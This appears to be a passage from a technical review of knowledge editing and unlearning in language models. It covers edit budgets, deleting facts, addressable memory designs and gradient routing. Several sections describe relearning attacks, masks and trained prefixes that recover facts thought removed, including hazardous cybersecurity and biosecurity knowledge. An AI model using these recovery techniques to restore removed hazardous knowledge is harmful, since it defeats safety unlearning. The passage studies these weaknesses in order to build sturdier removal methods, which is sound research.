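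A doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that no method can make many edits in sequence. According to its theorem, an edit can't combine perfect locality with perfect generalisation if a matrix stores more features than it has dimensions. For Llama-2 7B, Guo derives a limit of about 13 edits, after which the model should be retrained.

The theorem assumes $n$ features stored in $d$ dimensions, with $\alpha = n/d$ greater than 1, and keys that are nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of about $c/\sqrt{d}$. An edit that changes one value by $\delta$ must then change the average other value by at least

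$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert\delta\rVert\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

The qualitative part is sound, for the same reason as in the memory with three facts, where the edited key was a weighted sum of the others. Guo's argument for the exact formula is less rigorous. It counts the constraints that an edit can't satisfy and assumes that each corresponding fact receives the full interference, although a least-squares solution would spread the error over all the facts. The formula still gives about the right size, 0.009 of the intended change for Guo's values, compared with a typical value of 0.011 for the whitened edit from the last section.

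The budget follows from dividing a tolerance $\tau$ by the disturbance from one edit of typical size $\eta$:

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

With $d = 4{,}096$, $\alpha = 2.1$, $c = 1.10$, $\eta = 0.87$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this is 12.8. The argument fails here because it adds the disturbances as if they all pointed in the same direction. The proof treats the edits as independent, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to their number. The disturbance therefore grows with the square root of the number of edits, and with the proof's variance it would take about 85 edits to reach the tolerance. Guo also uses Markov's inequality, which can limit how often a disturbance is large but can't show that it must become large.

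Setting $d$ to 4,096 raises a further problem, because ROME edits the down-projection, whose keys in Llama-2 7B have 11,008 components. Guo's figures imply about 8,600 features. If only these features entered the down-projection, their keys could all be linearly independent, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The hidden layer may represent more features, but then Guo's value for $\alpha$ is wrong.

Guo's experiments support the budget better than the proof does. After ROME edits to Llama-2 7B, the model retained 99.1 per cent of 5,000 facts from the TriviaQA dataset after one edit, 90.8 per cent after 10, 84.1 per cent after 15 and 58.1 per cent after 50. Retention fell below 90 per cent close to the predicted 13 edits. However, Guo chose the tolerance to match the point where retention on TriviaQA visibly declines, and tolerances between 0.05 and 0.15 would give budgets from 6 to 19 edits.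 The decline was also steady, with no sudden change near 13.

The prediction for MEMIT was less accurate. Guo allows a separate budget for each edited layer, which comes to 38 edits for three layers. Guo writes that MEMIT kept retention above 90 per cent until about 25 edits, but the thesis's table gives 90.4 per cent at 15 edits and 83.7 per cent at 25.

Longer sequences refute Guo's claim that the budget limits all methods, though not the impossibility of a perfect edit, since none of them is perfect. Llama 3 8B has the same width of 4,096, so the same constants would allow 64 edits across AlphaEdit's five layers. In Eskandar and colleagues' test, AlphaEdit still scored 0.94 for locality and 0.84 for generalisation after 100 edits, and LOKI scored 0.88 and 0.87 after 1,000. The figure of thirteen edits fairly describes how soon ROME damages Llama-2 7B, but the overlap between the model's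 features does not impose that limit on other editors.

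## Removing a fact rather than overwriting it

An edit that changes a network's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome" succeeds as soon as "Rome" scores higher than "Paris". Removing a fact, such as someone's private address, is harder because the old answer has to disappear from the readout for every key that retrieves it, and nobody knows the exact key and value under which a trained network stored it.

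Suppose a matrix stores Paris under the key (1, 0), and an editor working from one prompt estimates the key as (0.8, 0.6). The values for Paris and Rome are perpendicular. Under the estimated key, the editor could either add 1.5 times Rome to hide Paris or subtract 0.8 times Paris, which is what the memory returns for that key. The table gives the resulting scores for three keys. The third key comes from a rewording of the prompt and has a cosine of 0.96 with the stored key.

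| Key | Paris, before any change | Rome, after adding Rome | Paris, after subtracting Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's estimate (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Stored key (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Rewording (0.96, -0.28) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Adding Rome doesn't change Paris's scores, but Paris drops to second place for the first two keys and still ranks first for the rewording. Subtracting Paris instead removes its score completely for the editor's own key. For the other two keys, a third to a half of Paris's score remains, and because nothing competes with it, the decoder still outputs "Paris". Subtracting Paris and also writing Rome at full strength gives "Rome" for all three keys. So the same error in the key makes the deletion fail but not the overwrite.

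Removing a fact is difficult because its key is unknown, since exact subtraction works in a memory whose contents are known. In *Kathleen Remembers* (2026), subtraction cut recall of one fact from about 82 per cent to 4 per cent, chance level, and left the other facts intact.

Pushing the old answer down too far also fails. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call a fact removed only if the weights no longer depend on the answer. In their notation, $\theta$ is the original weights, $U$ the removal procedure and $Y$ the answer, and the mutual information between the new weights and the answer must be zero:

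$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

If "Paris" scores far below every other city, its unusually low score reveals the answer. A better target is a model that never saw the fact. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared several methods with models retrained without the unwanted data. Methods that suppress the old answers overshot and were about twice as far from the retrained models as methods that try to restore the earlier behaviour.

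### Copies in other places

Even an exact deletion from one matrix can leave the fact elsewhere. Suppose four layers each add 1 to the score for Paris. An editor can overwrite the answer by making one layer add 5 to the score for Rome. But deleting the fact from one layer leaves three quarters of Paris's score, so a full deletion has to change all four layers. Later layers may also make up for part of the loss, as they have in experiments that switched off a layer.

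Chen, Cao and colleagues found that different wordings of a fact can depend on different neurons, which causes a similar problem. A deletion therefore has to cover wordings the editor may not have thought of, and covering each one adds to the collateral change.

Some knowledge is stored in the vectors that a model assigns to its input tokens, outside the MLP blocks. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) removed 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, from these vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, this alone reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts from 84 to 46 per cent; guessing would give 25 per cent. Adding noise of similar size to the same vectors left accuracy at 77 per cent. Deleting a concept only from the MLP blocks would leave whatever these vectors contribute in place.

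A model may also be able to infer the deleted fact. If it still associates the Eiffel Tower with the Champ de Mars and the Champ de Mars with Paris, it can work out the tower's city even if the direct link between the two has been completely removed. The editor then has to remove one of those other facts too, or accept that the model can still infer the answer.

### Finding the old answer in an edited model

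Researchers can look for a hidden answer by ranking the possible answers at every layer instead of only at the output. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) did this for edited models that gave the new answer to one prompt and the old answer to another. The old answer ranked behind the new one in the earlier layers but then overtook it. The study attributes this to later attention blocks, which bring information about the old answer to the last token position.

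In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether breaking an edit brings the old fact back. They trained a single mask, used across many edits, that sets between 4 and 15 per cent of an edited matrix's weights to zero. Before masking, models edited with ROME or MEMIT ranked the old answer above the new one in at most 7 per cent of cases. With the mask, they did so for 68 to 82 per cent of edits not used to train it. The mask can't contain the answers to facts it was never trained on, so the old answers must have survived in the model.

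Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress old facts by writing a signal so strong that later attention blocks concentrate on it. In GPT-2 XL, the original model gave its own answers an average probability of 0.045, while the model edited with ROME gave the new answers 0.87. But the mask changes only one layer, so the old answer could come entirely from other layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the edited matrix still holds it.

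Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, changed only the input to the edited models. They trained a single prefix on some edited facts and tested it on others. Across three models and five editing methods, it restored the original model's top answer for 80 per cent of the held-out facts. A prefix made of ordinary text did so for 49 per cent. In the small matrix, Paris likewise returned when the key shifted, although a prefix can also affect the later layers directly. Such prefixes also improved recall in unedited models by 54 per cent, so they may work partly by improving recall in general.

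*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that further training sometimes erased an edit without restoring the original answer. One model had been edited to answer "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris", and after further training it answered "London". In such cases, the edit may have cancelled the old value, or the further training may have damaged both the old value and the edit.

### Retraining on some of the removed facts

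*Unlearning* methods train a model to lose a body of knowledge, usually without supplying new answers. Deeb and Roger tested three of them on Llama 3 8B. They divided a set of facts into five groups, chosen so that knowing some facts would not help in guessing the rest. After making the model unlearn all five groups, they retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth.

For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the model regained at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure overstates how much knowledge came back, because the questions were multiple-choice and some correct answers would come from guessing. If the original model scored 68 per cent and guessing alone would score 25 per cent, regaining 88 per cent of the original accuracy means regaining about 81 per cent of the accuracy above chance.

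Hinton and Plaut (1987) showed this effect long before language models, in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. They trained a small network on 100 random associations, then disrupted these by teaching it five new ones. When they retrained it on only 10 of the originals, the other 90 at first improved almost as much. The retraining pushed the shared weights back towards their old values, which improved every association that used them.

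Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, worked out the size of this effect for a linear network with one output and $n$ weights. Let $v$ be random damage to the weights. Relearning $m$ associations removes the part of $v$ that lies in the $m$ dimensions spanned by their keys. On average, this is a fraction $m/n$ of its squared length, so for any other association with a random key $x$,

$$\frac{\text{expected squared error after relearning}}{\text{expected squared error before}} = 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

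In simulations with 100 weights, relearning 50 associations halved the error on the other 50. The two groups were unrelated, so the improvement did not come from generalisation.

If the damage was random, the formula can't explain the language model's recovery. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 facts, and the keys of a down-projection in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 components, so by this rough calculation retraining should have repaired only about 4 per cent of the squared damage. For retraining to repair nearly all of it, the damage must have been concentrated in a few directions that many facts share.

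Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that most of the change unlearning made to the MLP activations in Llama 3.1 8B lay along the few directions in which those activations already varied most. Retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change along these directions, but much less along the others. So the unlearning had mostly shifted what the facts had in common, and retraining on a few examples could undo that shift.

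The features that facts share may include the structure of the sentences that state them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on harmless sentences with a similar structure brought back more unlearned content than training on sentences about the same topic. We would expect this result if structure contributes more to the keys than topic does.

### Stored all along, or learned again?

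The model may have lost the facts and then relearned them or inferred them from what it still knew. Deeb and Roger tested for relearning using invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen any of these people scored at most 31 per cent on the fifth group after training on the other four, so the training examples revealed very little about the fifth.

The researchers also ran the test on a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, but retraining on some of the birth years raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent. The test can therefore detect hidden facts.

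The main result is harder to interpret. When ordinary fine-tuning had taught the model the random birth years, recovery was still high after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal vectors. After the other two methods, it was below 35 per cent, close to chance. Historical dates came back after all three. The model may have inferred some of them, because historical dates, unlike random birth years, are connected to much else that a model learns. Pretraining text also repeats them in many wordings, which would leave more copies to recover. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

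*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) ruled out relearning by never showing the model the old facts again. The researchers trained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new people whose details overlapped with group B's. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered while training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. The recovery can only have come from information that survived the collapse.

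A small associative memory reproduced all three stages. Its keys share a common direction $\mu$:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Because the keys share a part, learning the new facts moves the readouts of all the old ones in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the facts in group A but barely changes the differences between their readouts. Once the memory has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them too, and further training reverses it. Changes specific to each old fact build up more slowly and are not reversed. When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the update that acts on the shared direction, recall of group A returned almost completely.

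These experiments concern accidental forgetting, but they show how a network can stop giving an answer while the fact stays in its weights. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports a similar result after deliberate suppression in a small network, where a feature could stay readable even when it was too weak to affect the output. The paper states that this does not establish how unlearning works in language models.

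### Methods that resist recovery

If ordinary unlearning mainly changes what facts have in common, a better method should change what is specific to each one. In Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), Xiao and colleagues remove the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the rest. They got their best results by combining MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that filters similar directions out of the weight updates. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions about held-out facts in Deeb and Roger's test, where guessing gives about 25%.

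| Subject | Original model | RMU | RMU, after retraining | Best combination | Best combination, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biosecurity | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The best combination also kept general knowledge within about one point of the original, while RMU lost between 8 and 20 points. CIR accounted for much of the resistance to retraining. On cybersecurity, accuracy after retraining was 55.8 per cent with neither technique, 52.0 with MCU alone, 37.2 with CIR alone and 31.6 with both.

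Suslik and colleagues obtained a similar improvement by also editing the token vectors. After retraining on text about the removed concepts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70 to 76 per cent of questions about them correctly when they had been removed with two earlier methods, but 35 per cent when they had been removed with the full method. The full method also did more damage to neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels, where accuracy fell from 92 to 76 per cent. Because the retraining text covered the same concepts as the questions, some of the regained accuracy may be new learning. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also resisted retraining better than the standard method it was compared with, but the same problem applies because the retraining used samples of the removed material itself.

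Low accuracy after retraining still doesn't prove that the facts are gone. By Xiao and colleagues' own approximation, the share of a change that $T$ steps of retraining reverse along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps, so the facts may only be slower to return. Xiao and colleagues argue that retraining could not reliably rebuild these directions even with unlimited steps, but their experiments cover only limited retraining.

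The results also depend on the choice of test. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that some retraining settings recovered nothing from any model, while others damaged every model too much to show anything. A stronger test recovered most of the removed content from some models that had seemed robust in a weak one.

A simple memory can fail the retraining test even with all its facts intact. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) weakened a linear network by shrinking all its weights towards zero instead of damaging them randomly. Relearning some associations then made the others worse. But halving every weight, for example, leaves all the associations in place at half strength, and doubling the weights restores them exactly.

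## Memories built so that facts can be found and replaced

Ordinary training keeps no record of the keys and values required for exact deletion. Several newer designs avoid this problem by storing facts at known locations. The least invasive designs store each edit alongside a trained model and leave its weights unchanged. Others change how the model is built or trained.

### Stores attached to a finished model

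Most of the separate stores descend from GRACE (2023), which attaches a *codebook*, a list of keys and values, to one layer. The key for an edit is the vector that reaches the layer when the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". The value is a vector trained to make the model output "Rome". If a later prompt produces a vector within a set distance of the key, the layer uses the stored value; otherwise the model runs as before. The storage is local because each edit has its own entry and deleting the entry undoes the edit.

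GRACE rarely applies an edit when the question is reworded. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) tested it after 10,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 1.00 for both edit success and locality, but 0.03 for generalisation.

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) stores edits in a matrix instead of a list. It adds a second down-projection, initially filled with zeros, to one MLP block. In Llama 3 8B, each edit may change only 4,096 of the new matrix's 14,336 columns. To choose them, MEMOIR averages each hidden neuron's response over the prompt, subtracts that neuron's average for 100 unrelated prompts, and takes the 4,096 highest results. A shuffle then maps these positions to other columns, which steers the changes away from the most influential neurons. Similar prompts still get similar sets of columns because the shuffle never changes.

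MEMOIR also keeps a list of these sets. For each new prompt, it finds the edit whose columns overlap most with the prompt's columns. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the model adds the output of that edit's columns; otherwise, the added matrix stays off. The table shows scores for Llama 3 8B after 15,000 single edits from ZsRE. WISE, which also stores edits separately, trains a copy of a layer's weights on the edits and uses a router to choose between the copy and the original.

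| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Edits in MEMOIR share far more weights than items do in Kanerva's memory. Two random sets of 4,096 columns share about 1,170, or 29 per cent, and after 1,000 edits an average column has taken part in 286 of them. Sparseness alone therefore protects only part of what the model knew. When Wang and colleagues removed the matching step, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.68 and generalisation from 0.85 to 0.77. They also found that using too many columns per edit caused edits to overwrite one another, as the theory of sparse addressing predicts, while using too few left too little room to learn each edit.

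HoReN returns to GRACE's codebook and changes how it compares vectors. It scales keys and queries to length 1, so only their directions matter, and accepts a match if the cosine exceeds a threshold. Before comparing, it moves the query $q$ slightly towards the stored keys that it most resembles:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta K q), \qquad q' \propto 0.9\,q + 0.1\,\frac{K^\top p}{\lVert K^\top p\rVert}$$

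The rows of $K$ are the stored keys, and $\beta$ is 20. This is a damped step of a modern Hopfield network, which retrieves patterns with the same softmax weighting as attention. In Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 edits, ignoring the vectors' lengths raised generalisation from 0.07 to 0.33, and adding the Hopfield step raised it to 0.93. After 50,000 single edits, edit success, generalisation and locality were all still above 0.89.

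The Hopfield step may matter less than these figures suggest. If it moves a query straight towards the right key, it raises a cosine similarity from 0.82 to 0.85, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold slightly. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much lowering the threshold alone would have achieved.

It's also hard to say whether HoReN is better than MEMOIR, because the two studies report different scores for the same method. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, GRACE scored 0.37 for generalisation in the MEMOIR study and 0.02 in the HoReN study.

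### Exact deletion and outdated facts

TANSAR attaches a correlation matrix memory to a frozen language model and records the key, value and strength of every association added to the matrix. It deletes an edit by subtracting that edit's term from the matrix. With 20,000 associations stored, Abdulla and colleagues measured 13.6 milliseconds for an edit and 16.3 milliseconds for a deletion on an ordinary processor.

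When an edit replaces a fact, TANSAR also records a rule that the old fact no longer holds. To answer a question that takes several steps, it searches for chains of stored facts, discards any that break a rule, and passes on only the values along the best remaining chain. Abdulla and colleagues tested this with questions of two to four steps on an artificial network of about 3,000 facts and 450 edits. The outdated facts were still in the memory. The table compares TANSAR with other ways of reading the same keys and values.

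| Method | Correct answers (per cent) | Answers that contradict an edit (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole sum | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| TANSAR without the rules | 74.9 | 25.1 |
| TANSAR | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Hopfield retrieval, outdated facts kept | 76 to 78 | 22 to 24 |
| Hopfield retrieval, outdated facts deleted | 100 | 0 |

The Hopfield figures exclude one setting that retrieved nothing because it spread its weights too evenly. Reading the whole sum failed because of crosstalk among thousands of related facts. TANSAR succeeds because its register lets it read a few terms separately, so its accuracy comes from the register rather than the superposed matrix. The register must also mark which facts are out of date, because an old fact and its replacement have nearly the same key and sharpening cannot identify the newer one.

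HoReN has this weakness because, when a new edit matches an existing entry but gives a different answer, it adds a second entry and leaves the first in place. Suppose an editor changes the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome and later, with the same prompt, to Madrid. The two keys are identical, so HoReN can't choose Madrid over Rome by comparing them.

TANSAR's results come from simulations that used artificial hidden states and replaced the language model with a stand-in that answered from the unedited facts. Nobody has yet shown that the system works while a real model generates text.

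### Deciding when an edit applies

Storing edits separately avoids collateral changes to the weights, but the system must then decide whether each edit applies to a given prompt. In a codebook, an edit about the Eiffel Tower is applied to a question about the Louvre either fully or not at all. The threshold for applying an edit must therefore accept rewordings of the edited prompt and reject questions about related facts, which is possible only if the rewordings are closer to the edited prompt than those questions are.

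Deciding whether an edit applies to a question is easy on ZsRE because its control questions are about unrelated things. It is harder on WikiBigEdit, where the control questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts. There, HoReN's locality fell to between 0.63 and 0.68, and its generalisation to about 0.76. AlphaEdit did worse, with a locality of only 0.17 to 0.27, but HoReN still applied many edits to questions they did not concern. Fang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the longer and less regular prompts, which make the keys noisier.

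Pulling queries more strongly towards stored keys would not solve this. Fang and colleagues point out that repeating the Hopfield step until it settles would draw every query towards the stored keys, including queries unrelated to any edit. This is why HoReN takes only one small step.

A memory can also be designed to return no answer when the match is unclear. TANSAR measures how far the strongest stored association dominates the others and answers only when this measure passes a threshold set on labelled examples. In one test with 4,096 stored facts, half the queries were reworded questions that drifted towards another fact on the same topic, and half asked for facts that were not in the memory. Without a threshold, 66 per cent of the answers were wrong. With a threshold chosen to keep errors below 5 per cent, the memory answered 16.8 per cent of the queries, all correctly. It could have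 answered about 34 per cent correctly, so the threshold also blocked roughly half of the correct answers.

### Replacing a whole MLP

If an MLP contained a known list of facts and nothing else, an editor could replace it with a new one trained on the corrected list. Garcia and colleagues call this MLP swapping. They tested it in a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote each of 16,384 books, with 16 wordings for each fact. The table gives the harmonic mean of edit success, generalisation and locality.

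| Facts edited (per cent) | MLP swapping | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.729 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.179 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.550 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

At 10 per cent, perplexity on all the words other than authors' names rose by only 2 per cent.

The comparison gives swapping an advantage, because the new MLP trains on the correct answers to all 16,384 questions, while AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME have to preserve the unedited facts without rewriting them. No such complete list of questions and answers exists for a real language model. Swapping also changes what counts as an edit, because the new MLP stores every fact afresh and nobody needs to know where the old one stored them.

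The transformer also had to keep its facts in that one MLP. Garcia and colleagues trained the MLP first, froze it, and then trained the rest of the model around it. A small second component learned the sentence patterns, and a router mixed the outputs of the two. Each book title and author's name was a single token. They also removed the connections that normally carry information past the attention and MLP blocks, and fixed some of the attention weights. In related experiments with artificial facts, transformers with MLPs of the same size held two to eight times as many facts under a looser test that let attention help store them. This suggests that confining facts to a replaceable part leaves storage in the rest of the model unused.

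The new part also has to produce vectors that the rest of the model can use. When an MLP was trained only to rank the right author first, it answered every question correctly on its own, but the transformer around it answered only about 90 per cent correctly. Garcia and colleagues therefore trained the MLP to reproduce each author's whole vector. An earlier version of this work, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), had found a general trade-off between how many facts an MLP can hold and how well a transformer can use it.

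A second version of the experiment is relevant to the prediction that memories with spare room are easier to edit. It used an MLP twice as wide, with weights set by a formula rather than by gradient descent. With 10 per cent of the facts edited, the best of the ordinary editors scored 0.847, up from 0.550 in the first version. The improvement may be due to the extra width or to the different way of setting the weights.

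### Memory slots inside the model

A *memory layer* gives a language model a large pool of slots that store values, and each token uses only a few of them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found that simply fine-tuning such a layer on new facts still caused catastrophic forgetting, so using few slots per token is not enough to keep facts apart. A batch of text uses between a thousand and a million slots, many of which other text also uses.

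The paper addresses this by updating only the slots that are specific to the new fact. It borrows TF-IDF, a formula from document search that scores a word highly if it is common in one document and rare in the rest. The method scores slots instead of words, and compares their use on the new fact with their use on a background collection of text that the model should still handle well. A slot that helps with nearly every sentence about a location gets a low score, even if the model uses it heavily for the new fact. The method then fine-tunes only the highest-scoring slots. These are far fewer than the slots the batch uses, but updating them is enough to learn the facts equally well. Whitening has a similar purpose in ROME.

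Memory layers can also be added to a model that has already been trained. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They chose memory slots by how surprising their use was compared with background text, and report that the model learned new facts with little forgetting.

### Looking up phrases

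Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses the text itself as the address. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works. At each position, the model takes the last few tokens, such as "the Eiffel Tower", and a fixed formula called a hash turns them into row numbers in several large tables. Different phrases can land on the same row of one table, but they are unlikely to collide in all of them. The rows together form a vector $e$, and the model adds

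$$\alpha\, W_V e, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h \cdot \overline{W_K e}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

to the residual stream. Here $h$ is the model's current vector, the bars mark rescaled vectors, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The gate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and closes when the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context. The original design also passes the result through a small filter that mixes in nearby positions. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that the gate tends to open for names of several tokens and for fixed phrases.

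Addressable memory improved these models. Cheng and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed number of parameters between Engram tables and the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Models did best when the tables got 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. A model with 27 billion parameters and Engram scored 3.4 points higher on a test of general knowledge (MMLU) and 5.0 points higher on a test of reasoning (BBH) than a model without Engram that had the same size and used the same amount of computation. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows in advance from cheaper memory. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters there slowed the model by less than 3 per cent.

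Large models have since adopted the idea. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters in two layers, each with 24 tables of about 16 million rows. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies a similar memory.

But the rows belong to phrases, not facts. Whatever the model keeps under "Eiffel Tower" may help with its city, its height and its opening date alike. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, worked out how to edit facts in such a memory. They have the model write several wordings of the fact, then search for one change $\delta$ to the retrieved vector that produces the new answer in all of them. Finally, they divide this change among the rows. Let $A$ have a row for each wording and a column for each phrase, with a 1 where the wording uses the phrase and a 0 elsewhere, and let each row of $B$ be the change wanted for that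 wording. The updates to the phrases' rows are then

$$U = (A^\top A + \Lambda)^{-1} A^\top B$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of penalties, larger for short and common phrases. Transposed, this is MEMIT's formula with keys made of zeros and ones, and with these penalties in place of the covariance of old keys. So even here, the editor is updating a correlation matrix memory, but one with very sparse keys.

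Suppose a single wording uses "Eiffel Tower" with a penalty of 1 and "the Eiffel Tower" with a penalty of 0.25. The formula gives the shorter phrase one sixth of $\delta$ and the longer phrase two thirds. A question with a different word before "Eiffel Tower" receives only a sixth of the change, which is why the method needs several wordings.

The table shows results on CounterFact in per cent.

| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
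|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| Fine-tuning only the memory, at the subject | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Restricting fine-tuning to the subject's rows was enough to protect neighbouring facts, and EngramEdit mainly improved generalisation. When models wrote out their reasoning, those edited with EngramEdit answered nearly three times as many of MQuAKE's multi-step questions correctly as those edited with the strongest other method, possibly because Engram layers sit fairly early in the network (blocks 2 and 15 in DeepSeek's model), so later layers can use the new fact.

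As with ROME, CounterFact's locality score does not detect damage to other facts about the edited subject. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in" use the same rows at the end of the name, and the gate's input there comes from the same words. The edit therefore adds the same vector in both cases, although the search for $\delta$ penalises changes in how the model describes the tower.

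### Choosing where training writes

Developers can also decide in advance which weights learn which material. *Gradient Routing* (2024) masks gradients so that training text about a chosen subject changes only the weights set aside for it. Removing those weights later should remove what the model learned about that subject.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a successor called Selective Gradient Masking with leaving the unwanted texts out of the training data. It tested both methods on an artificial two-language dataset and on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Masking gave a better trade-off between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. It also still worked when some unwanted texts were unlabeled, since little of their content leaked into the other weights. This is probably because once the reserved weights predict such texts well, only a small error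 remains for the other weights to learn from. The removed knowledge was also hard to restore by further training, unlike knowledge removed by unlearning after training. However, masking uses computing power less efficiently.

Relocating knowledge in a finished model is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries this in a mixture-of-experts model by setting aside removable experts for hazardous knowledge. Training on hazardous texts updates only those experts, and training on general texts updates only the original ones, with the removable experts switched off. The paper argues that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts is then no longer reinforced and decays. But attention and the token vectors stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge in them remains. Knowledge that seems to have decayed can also come back after a little retraining, as tests of unlearning have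 shown.

The same technique works on behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains two small sets of added weights, one to keep and one to discard. When the method detects unintended behaviour during training, it blocks the update to the set to keep and doubles the update to the set to discard.

Gradient routing assigns a set of weights to a whole subject, such as biology, rather than to each fact within it. Doing this for individual facts would require a label for each fact in the training data and a set of weights for each label.

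### What an address costs

Giving every fact its own entry takes far more space than superposing them. HoReN adds about 4,080 parameters per edit, while the MLP that held the 16,384 authors in the swapping experiment had about 393,000 weights, or 24 per fact. At HoReN's rate, a store as large as an 8-billion-parameter model would hold only about two million facts. That is plenty for corrections, and 50,000 of them would add only about 2.5 per cent to a model of that size. MEMOIR's added matrix has a fixed size of 59 million weights, which HoReN exceeds after about 14,400 edits. But MEMOIR's edits share those weights, and its scores decline as edits accumulate.

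Keeping facts in separate entries also loses the generalisation between related facts that overlapping storage provides, because a codebook entry changes only the answers to questions that match it. HoReN treats its edits as independent, and Fang and colleagues leave reasoning across several edits to later work. In a test by Wang and colleagues, MEMOIR scored 0.99 on the edited prompts after 75 edits to GPT-J, but only 0.38 on more complex text about the same subjects. On that text, the unedited model scored 0.21 and GRACE scored 0.28.

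The designs also differ in how far they have been tested. Fang and colleagues ran HoReN on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and its scores held up after 10,000 edits to the largest. In GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, they had to attach the codebook to an attention layer, and generalisation was only 0.66. MLP swapping has worked in a one-layer transformer. Engram is the only one reported in a model at or near several hundred billion parameters, and the developers added it to increase capacity, not to make single facts editable.
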